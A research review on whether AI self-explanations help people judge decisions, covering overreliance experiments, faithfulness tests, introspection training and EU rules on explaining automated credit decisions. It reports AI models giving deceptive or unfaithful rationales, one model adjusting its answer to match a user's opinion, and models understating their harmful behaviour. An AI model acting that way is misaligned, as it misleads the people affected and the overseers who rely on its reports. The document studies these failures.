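The researchers also tried having the system highlight evidence for its second most likely answer when it was unsure. Participants agreed with the system less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve. Someone who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer, and the system may not have helped with that.

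Asking people whether they find explanations useful is a poor substitute for measuring how well they decide. For beer reviews, 53% of participants found adaptive explanations useful when a person had chosen the highlights, compared with 38% when the software had. The more popular explanations didn't lead to significantly better decisions.

### Explanations from language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). Theta gave the wrong answer half the time, which participants weren't told. The researchers used ChatGPT to write Theta's explanations, and varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

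| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers (a) | Agreed with wrong answers (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the agreement rates themselves. An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones.

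Explanations did slightly more good than harm on average. Over equal numbers of right and wrong answers, participants' accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7% with an explanation, and to 52.6% with sources alone. But the average for explanations combines better judgments of right answers with worse judgments of wrong ones. If these had been decisions about people, someone given a wrong decision would have been less likely to have it caught when it came with an explanation.

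The participants also rated how well Theta had justified each answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. This result conflicts with the expectation among defenders of Justifiable AI that weak arguments will expose bad recommendations.

Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65.3% without an explanation or sources to 27.6% with an explanation. That could matter a good deal to a refused applicant, whose best chance of discovering the postcode rule may be to write back and ask what else the lender considered.

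Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions evidently helped people reject wrong answers, but most still accepted them. This comparison is weaker than the others because it involves only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

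In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of a wrong verdict. They had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave a verdict of true or false on each headline, and participants could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

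A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Most of the change in belief therefore came from the verdict, but the explanation added substantially to it.

Danry and colleagues also found that explanations for wrong verdicts changed people's ratings more than explanations for right ones. They hadn't planned this comparison, and they suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. The effect may also arise simply because someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to lower her rating when the system labels it false, but much more room to raise it when the system labels it true.

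Readers had some defence against bad logic. When an explanation didn't support the verdict, people believed false headlines less, by about 0.35 points, but the effect for true headlines was too uncertain to count as a finding. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not detectably better protected. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also reports that people who said they knew a lot about a headline's subject believed false headlines slightly more when they saw a deceptive explanation.

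The earlier version also included trivia, and one item shows how hard it is to be sure which explanations are deceptive. The researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake doesn't affect the main published results, which concern only the headlines.

GPT-3 and the version of ChatGPT behind Theta are far behind current models. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would increase overreliance by removing one of the few clues that reduced it. They also make fewer mistakes, so people would have fewer wrong answers to accept. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, though about politics, give little reason to think that people have become better at noticing false claims.

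### Clinicians shown what was wrong with the model

A faithful explanation should in principle help people judge an answer better than an argument for it would, because the explanation can reveal that a model relied on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without explanations.

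Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations highlighted the parts of an image that the model had used. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' own University of Michigan, describes explanations that pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

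*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on PSNet, a US government patient safety website, reports that clinicians diagnosed patients correctly 73% of the time on their own. An ordinary model's predictions and explanations together raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased models' predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

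This result is worrying for anyone hoping that faithful explanations will be enough, because the explanations contained evidence that the model was at fault and the readers were trained professionals. The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment had done much better when explanations highlighted snow behind a wolf. But they had studied machine learning and were asked to judge the model, while the clinicians were asked to diagnose a patient. It is also easier to see that snow isn't part of a wolf than to work out why an explanation highlights a patient's bones. A clinician who noticed the problem would still have had to ignore the prediction and make the diagnosis unaided.

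The experiment used written cases, so nobody's health depended on the answers. Clinicians might consider a real patient more carefully, but they might also have less time.

Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the predictions. The last improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The reviewers rated only 15.7% of the studies they covered as having a low risk of bias, so claims about the clinical benefits of explanations generally rest on weak evidence.

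### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations have sometimes reduced overreliance. Danry and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people worked with a simulated AI system to solve mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the system's answer easier to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain by checking.

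Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the experiment with beer reviews and logic questions, argued more generally that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this well, because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a review don't, because a reader still has to read the rest to tell whether the review is positive overall.

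The account fits the experiment with Theta reasonably well. Sources gave people a way to check an answer and reduced overreliance, while explanations alone gave them more claims to believe. But checking still took effort, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. People averaged 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but didn't open any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to open sources.

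Overreliance can be a sensible choice for a reviewer because checking takes time. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to check a loan file properly, a proper check always finds any mistake, and a mistake she misses means an hour of extra work later. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, checking saves her 12 minutes of later work on average, so it is worth doing. If the system is wrong only 10% of the time, checking saves six minutes but takes ten, and she will be tempted to skip it.

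If the rationale lists where in the file each fact appears, a check takes only three minutes, and the officer again has a reason to do it. That holds until the system's error rate falls below 5%, when a check saves her, on average, less than the three minutes it takes. The better the system, the quicker a check must be to remain worth her time. Her calculation also leaves out the applicant, who loses far more than an hour if a wrong refusal goes through. An employer that wants officers to check for the applicant's sake has to give them the time and some reason to do it.

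Decisions about people are harder to verify than solutions to mazes. An officer can compare an income of 44,000 euros with a payslip in seconds, but she can't learn from the file whether the lender should count a postcode against anyone. A rationale might also lead her to check the wrong thing. If the postcode decided the case but the rationale cites the applicant's income, she will confirm the figure and feel that she has checked the decision.

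### How fair a refusal seems

Studies of people affected by decisions often measure how fair a decision seems to them rather than whether they can tell that it is wrong. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a study from a Max Planck institute in Germany, had 4,250 people rate three refusals by public authorities. The authorities had refused an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student's application to a master's programme in psychology. Some participants read letters signed by an official, while others read letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

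The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, one version gave no reason, and another mentioned only the "applicable regulations". A third gave general criteria, such as the capacity of the centres and the need for care close to home. The remaining two added details about the mother's own case. One said that the centres she had chosen were full, and the other that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away.

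The table shows how much each kind of reason raised perceived fairness on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the outcome | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and what caused the outcome | +0.82 | +1.22 |

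Henning and Langenbach found that individual reasons raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones. Without any reason, people rated automated decisions about 0.58 points less fair than human decisions. The gap shrank to 0.21 points when the letter explained what would have changed the outcome, and to 0.17 when it explained the cause. With individual reasons, they could no longer detect a gap in the refugee and university cases, but a smaller one remained in the daycare case.

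People thought the decision fairer even when the letter merely mentioned the applicable regulations. Such a mention gives the recipient almost no information, because every authority is supposed to follow the regulations. When an official had refused the student, this empty reason did about as well as an individual one. Henning and Langenbach suggest that a very long set of admission criteria may have put people off the fuller letters in that case. They note that public agencies could benefit from such minimal reasons, which are easy to automate, but add that perceived fairness may not be the main consideration in choosing how to explain a decision.

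How fair a decision seems matters because people who think an authority has treated them fairly are more likely to cooperate with it, and because a letter that addresses someone's own case shows them more respect than a standard paragraph. But the participants were rating letters to imaginary people and had nothing to lose. A mother who really needs the daycare place may be less easily satisfied. A later section describes experiments that regulators have run with consumers.

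### What acceptance shows when the decision is wrong

Henning and Langenbach didn't tell participants whether the decisions were correct. The daycare letter that participants rated as fairest said that the mother's chosen centres were full, but they had no way of knowing whether this was true. They would have given the letter the same rating even if a place had been free at one of the centres. An authority can therefore use such ratings to learn how its letters come across, but not whether its decisions are fair.

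The same problem affects complaints, which organisations may use to measure how well they decide. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. Its letters convince people at the rates in the first table, and everyone who is not convinced complains.

| Letters | Complaints about right refusals | Complaints about wrong refusals | Wrong refusals nobody complains about |
|---|---|---|---|
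| Ordinary | 80 | 140 | 60 |
| More persuasive | 16 | 20 | 180 |
| More revealing | 40 | 180 | 20 |

A manager who sees complaints fall from 220 to 36 might conclude that the rewritten letters are a success. But the lender would have made the same decisions, and 180 wrongly refused people would now accept their refusal. The revealing letters would look like a failure by comparison because they leave the number of complaints unchanged, even though they help another 40 wrongly refused people to come forward.

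Real applicants won't all behave like this. Many who don't believe a letter still won't complain, because they are busy, expect to lose or have found a loan elsewhere. Others will complain about a refusal they know to be right. An applicant also knows her own finances better than any reviewer does, so she may catch a false statement about her rent that an officer would miss. None of the experiments above tested how people respond to real decisions about themselves that the researchers knew to be wrong, so the figures in this example are only illustrative.

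How strongly people's acceptance of a decision indicates that it is right depends on how many times more likely they are to accept a right decision than a wrong one. With ordinary rationales, they are three times as likely, so their acceptance is some evidence that the decision is right. With the more persuasive rationales, they are only about 1.09 times as likely, so their acceptance is almost no evidence. People can therefore accept more decisions even as there is less reason to believe that the accepted ones are right.

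To estimate this ratio for its own letters, a lender could reopen a random sample of refusals, including those nobody had complained about, and ask experienced officers who hadn't seen the letters to decide them again. If the officers overturned refusals about as often among applicants who had accepted them as among those who had complained, the lender would know that acceptance was no evidence that a refusal was right. It could also test its reviewers by slipping files with known mistakes into their normal work and counting how many they passed.

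## How self-explanations are tested and trained for accuracy

Checking whether a model's rationales are true requires testing the model itself, either by running it again on altered cases or by examining its internal calculations. Slipping files with known mistakes into a reviewer's work tests only the reviewer. The tests below are for lenders, developers and auditors with access to the model.

### Changing one factor and running the decision again

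The experiments with planted hints, described earlier, are one version of a more general test. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe it in terms of influence and mention:

1. Give the model a case and record its decision.
2. Add or change one factor, run the case again and record whether the decision changes. If it does, the factor had influence.
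3. Ask the model to explain the second decision and record whether it mentions the factor.

In one example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to help. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might instead answer that Jordan wanted the credit. A faithful explanation of that second answer would mention the secrecy.

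Some earlier tests looked only at cases where the factor had changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by mentioning everything. Cheah and colleagues instead use the correlation between influence and mention across all cases. Suppose a lender changes the postcode on 1,000 applications, and this changes 200 decisions. The model mentions the postcode in 150 of those 200 cases and in 80 of the other 800. The correlation is

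(150 × 720 − 50 × 80) / √(200 × 800 × 230 × 770) ≈ 0.62

A model that always mentioned the postcode, or never did, would score 0.

A decision can also change by chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating a single run as conclusive, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model refuses an application 60% of the time, two runs of the identical file will disagree 48% of the time. The lender therefore has to compare refusal rates over many runs, which costs money. Arcuschin and colleagues, who searched for unmentioned factors in loan and hiring decisions, avoided about a third of the runs by stopping early when the result was clear.

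A factor can also matter without changing the decision. Under the invented lender's rule, someone who earns 44,000 euros, has missed one payment and lives in a flagged postcode scores 44. With an unflagged postcode he would score 52, and with no missed payments 54. Both scores are below 55, so the test would find no influence from either factor, even though removing both would have got him the loan. Measuring how far each change moves the score avoids this mistake. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a similar approach to language models, estimating how strongly each concept in a question affects the answer and comparing this with how often the model's explanations cite that concept as a cause.

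### A consistency test on the invented lender

The lender's letter about income passes the test above, because another 2,000 euros a year would have got the applicant her loan. To find the letter's flaw, an auditor needs a second file.

Suppose two loan applicants both earn 44,000 euros and have missed no payments. The one in a flagged postcode scores 54 and is refused, while the one in an unflagged postcode scores 62 and gets the loan. "Income too low" can't adequately explain the refusal, because the same income was high enough for the other applicant. The files differ only in postcode, so the postcode must explain the different outcomes.

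The auditor can test any specific reason this way, by working out what it implies about another application and then running that application.

| Stated reason | What should follow | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Income too low | Another applicant with the same income and record is refused | She scores 62 and is approved |
| Housing costs too high | The same applicant with a lower rent is approved | She still scores 54 and is refused |
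| Flagged postcode | The same applicant with an unflagged postcode is approved | She scores 62 and is approved |

Comparing the two files can also expose slanted reasoning, because it can show that the model judged the same debts more harshly for one applicant. But the test works only if the letter gives a specific reason. A letter that refers to "your circumstances as a whole" implies nothing about other applicants, so no second file could contradict it.

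*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers asked the model what a car should do if it would kill four men by continuing straight and four women by swerving. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

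### Predicting the model's other decisions

A true account of how a model decides should help a reader predict what it will do in similar cases. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed one test of it, in which a person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then infers how the model would answer other questions. A good explanation lets the reader predict answers to a wide range of questions, and those predictions are correct.

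The reader might have predicted the answers just as well without the explanation. More recent tests, such as the one in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), therefore have the reader predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues turn the difference into a measure called normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

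If readers predict 70% of decisions correctly without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. A negative gain means the explanations misled them.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave. The two cases in a pair usually came from real records and differed in at most two respects. Five other language models acted as readers. Every model's explanations helped these readers, with gains of between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was more capable, so they seem to contain some information that an outsider couldn't have worked out.

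However, in about 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. When the task was to predict income, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, rather than covering up a social bias. Race and sex may not have mattered much in these tasks, so the results don't contradict the studies of hiring and lending described earlier.

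A high average gain can hide errors in the cases that matter most. The surrogate described earlier, which left out postcodes, matched 940 of the invented lender's 1,000 decisions. If readers could predict 800 without a rationale, a rationale with the same omission would give a gain of 70%, but it would be wrong about everyone refused a loan because of their postcode.

Who reads the explanation also matters, because a language model may infer something that a person would miss, or share assumptions with the model it is predicting. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore uses both people and language models as readers.

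### Checking a rationale against the model's internal workings

Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model. One of its methods, activation patching, could test a rationale from a lender that uses a language model. An engineer runs the model on the refused application and on a copy with an unflagged postcode. She then repeats the first run, replacing part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from the second. If the refusal turns into an approval, the replaced part can carry the postcode's effect, and a rationale that leaves out the postcode is incomplete.

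This can help her trace how the postcode affected the decision, for example through the model's assessment of the applicant's debts. But the method can mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites research in which a replacement changed the output through a normally dormant parallel route, which the researchers could have mistaken for the one the model ordinarily used. The engineer also needs access to the model's internal state, which a lender that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

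### Training models to report their preferences

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues tested whether a model could report how much weight it gave to different factors. So that they would know the correct weights, they first taught two OpenAI models the preferences of 100 fictional characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five respects, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, much like the numbers in the invented lender's rule. They trained the models on 5,000 choices that followed these weights but never showed them the weights.

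The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was actually using, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each factor. In a second round, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 would be a perfect match.

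| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' low scores show that the other models weren't just making sensible guesses. The last two rows are the most encouraging, because nobody had taught the models any preferences for the new characters. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

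The experiment leaves open whether the models introspected, since learning a preference might also teach a model to describe itself as having it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that the experiment concerns stable traits, not the calculation behind a single answer. A model could correctly report that it usually gives little weight to postcodes and still be wrong about a case in which the applicant's postcode decided the outcome.

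*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), a follow-up that examined what happens inside such models, repeated the training with an open model, Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended preferences closely (0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

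Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers measured how much each internal component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then scored how similar the two patterns were. The score averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both relied most on the 38th layer, while in the inaccurate ones choosing relied most on the 49th. This suggests that a report is more likely to be accurate when it draws on the same internal information as the decision. An auditor could in principle check for this without knowing the correct report, but so far the evidence comes from models with artificial preferences.

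### Training models on experiments and confessions

Other researchers have trained models to predict the results of experiments on themselves. In one test in Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. The researchers removed the hint to see whether the answer changed, then trained a copy of the model to predict the result. Strictly speaking, the copy was explaining the original model, not itself. The trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model and 58.1% for a different model of about the same size trained on the same task. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes settings people must still validate such explanations with more rigorous methods.

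A model that can identify a factor that influenced its decision may still leave it out of its explanation. Cheah and colleagues trained two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models became much better at this, but when asked to explain their decisions, they often still wrote that the word had made no difference. Rewarding the models for mentioning a word if and only if it had influenced them worked better, raising the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to 0.54 for one model and 0.40 for the other.

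In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used the prediction test as a training signal. They added cues to questions, such as the user's own opinion, and rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the answer would have been without the cue. If the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence and was then trained on the new version. On one set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the second model could identify from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructing models to give faithful reasoning helped much less than training them to.

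*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on "confessions" (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), in which a model writes a confession after its main answer and is rewarded for the confession's honesty regardless of how well it did the task. A model can therefore earn a high score with an answer that breaks the rules and have no reason to hide this in the confession. The method reportedly missed few cases of misbehaviour, but it seems less suited to explaining why a loan was refused. If the lender has told its model to count postcodes against applicants, the model has broken no instruction and may have nothing to confess.

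### Causes that nobody planted

Developers can reward accurate explanations only if they know what an accurate explanation would be. Plunkett and colleagues knew which preferences the explanations should describe because they had instilled them. The researchers who added hints, words and opinions knew what effect one factor had because they could add and remove it. Cheah and colleagues note that nobody can write the right explanations once and reuse them, since a factor that sways one model may not sway another, or even the same model after more training. They measured influence only once, before training began, so part of the improvement they found may reflect changes in the models' decisions rather than better explanations.

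A lender could create a similar training signal from real applications by changing the income, postcode or employment record in each file, running its model again, and rewarding explanations that matched the results. But it would then already know how those factors affected its decisions. Self-explanations would be most useful for factors that nobody had thought to change, and the lender would have no results against which to check those explanations. The value of the training therefore depends largely on whether accuracy about known causes carries over to unknown ones.

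The evidence is mixed on whether such training carries over to new cases. Plunkett and colleagues' training carried over to preferences that nobody had instilled, and Hase and Potts's training on general-knowledge questions also improved reasoning about medicine and ethics. But Hase and Potts's training hardly helped with cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. A score combining correct detections and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57% for those cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. This could matter for refusals, which often depend on something that counts against the applicant. When there were no cues and the second model had to predict answers to related questions, its accuracy improved by only about two percentage points. One of Cheah and colleagues' models, trained to mention inserted words, became slightly better at mentioning a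 user's opinion (a correlation of 0.18), while the other did not.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when models were asked how they would behave, their answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they actually did, and understated harmful behaviour. Their answers about AI assistants in general predicted their own behaviour better (0.16), which suggests that the little they got right wasn't specific to them.

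The main training experiments used fictional characters, exam questions and short puzzles, so they provide little direct evidence about loans or benefits. A lender could run a more relevant experiment by training its model to report the effects of income and missed payments, but leaving postcodes out of the training. It would then change the postcodes in new files and check whether the model reported their effect. If the model did, the lender would have some reason to trust its reports about factors the lender hadn't tested.

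### Testing the ground itself

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a model had to judge whether someone was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered no, saying it was a minor matter. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It answered no again. The explanation was now accurate, but the user's opinion was still a bad reason for the answer.

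The invented lender's true letter about the postcode would also pass every test in this section, because they all compare the rationale with the model. To judge whether the postcode is a good reason for the decision, the lender has to compare the rule with what happens to borrowers.

The rule deducts eight points for a flagged postcode and adds half a point for every thousand euros of income, so living in a flagged postcode has the same effect on the score as earning 16,000 euros less. Someone who earns 60,000 euros in a flagged postcode and someone who earns 44,000 in an unflagged one both score 62 if neither has missed a payment. The lender approves both, so it can look up how often people in each group repaid. If 5% of the unflagged group defaulted but only 2% of the flagged group did, the deduction is too large.

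If the two groups defaulted equally often, the eight points would be a reasonable prediction, at least for people with these incomes. The deduction could still be unfair to an applicant who has never missed a payment. It could also be unlawful, depending partly on how closely the listed postcodes match population data on ethnic origin.

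## What the law requires decision-makers to tell people

Discrimination law can forbid the postcode deduction even if the lender never mentions it. Other laws govern what the lender has to tell the applicant. Most require an explanation of how the decision was made, and very few require an argument that it was right. They differ in who must give the explanation and what triggers that duty.

### The EU's general rule

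The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations that handle personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

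Recital 71 mentions an explanation, but Article 22 doesn't. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties by themselves, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) is a better basis for one. If a person asks, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision covered by Article 22, and about its significance and likely consequences for her.

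In *SCHUFA Holding*, a judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself a "solely" automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A lender had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company, told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, applicants would get no explanation from anyone, since the scoring company wouldn't owe them one and the lender usually wouldn't know how the company had calculated the score.

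How strongly a lender draws on a score is a question of fact. The credit officer in an earlier example who accepted 964 of 1,000 recommendations would probably count as drawing strongly on it. An officer who reads each file and often disagrees with the system would not, so her applicants would have to rely on some other rule.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not decide in *SCHUFA Holding* what an explanation has to contain, but it answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

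An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract for ten euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

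The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused because it thought the company had already done enough. CK then took the council to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

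That court saw clear signs that the company's account contradicted the facts. According to the information CK received, she had very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had found her unable to pay even ten euros a month.

The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could have used those scores to run the consistency test from the previous section, which compares the stated rule with what happened to other people.

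### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the official translations of the GDPR. It means "useful" in the Dutch version, "relevant" in the Romanian and "important" in the Polish. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be intelligible as well as relevant.

The Court then considered the purpose of the information. Because people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, the Court found that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit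 assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how it used them, though press releases don't bind the Court.

The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. The lender's letter about housing costs would fail because the lender applied no principle about housing costs. The lender's intention doesn't matter, so the letter would fail even if a language model had invented the reason and the lender sincerely believed it.

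A complex mathematical formula doesn't meet the requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court also held that complexity doesn't excuse a controller from explaining, so a company that uses a black box can't reply that nobody understands it.

The invented lender's rule is short enough to print in a letter, but many applicants would struggle to understand it. The lender would do better to tell the applicant that it took eight points off her score for her postcode and that she would otherwise have got the loan.

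The Court endorsed a similar approach, suggesting that the Viennese court might find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such counterfactual explanations appeal to companies because they can give them without disclosing a formula. But the Court didn't specify how many changes in "the personal data taken into account" a controller must report. The lender could report only the extra 2,000 euros of income and leave out the postcode. Since the Court also requires that the person affected can understand which data the lender used, one well-chosen counterfactual probably isn't enough.

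The Court didn't require any justification. A company that accurately described an absurd scoring rule would have complied with Article 15(1)(h), and the customer would then have something to contest. Discrimination law and other parts of the GDPR determine whether the company may use the rule.

### Who can check the account

The Viennese court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check whether the company's account was accurate. It worried that a right of access would be useless if companies could give incorrect information without anyone noticing.

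The Court of Justice's answer is only partly reassuring. CK can use her general right of access to check that her personal data are correct, and to obtain the profile the company made for the phone operator if it never sent her that. The company must also explain how it reached the real result, and why that result differed from the flattering one it had given her. The explanation of the logic must be true, but the Court didn't say that CK must be able to verify it.

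A data protection authority or a court may be able to check material that the person affected can't see. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and the expert's list of scores would have included other people's data. The Court held that a controller with such concerns must give the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A judge may pass some or all of it on to the other party. Austrian law generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a country can't fix the result in advance.

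This arrangement is sensible, since a judge can compare a hundred people's scores without publishing them. But it is slow, and few people would go through it over ten euros a month, as CK did. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, and the Court of Justice was still explaining what that ruling required in February 2025. The Court of Justice only interpreted the law and left the dispute itself to the court in Vienna.

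### Credit, high-risk AI and platform work

The Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, avoids the problem of the word "solely". Article 18(8) gives consumers rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the final decision. The creditor must, on request, give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The consumer can also give her point of view and ask the creditor to review the assessment and the decision. A directive works through national laws, so the exact wording that binds a lender depends on the country.

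Górski interprets this article as implying a duty to justify the decision. The text supports him only indirectly, because a creditor that has to review its decision after hearing objections will usually need some argument for keeping it. The explanation the article requires is of the assessment the creditor made.

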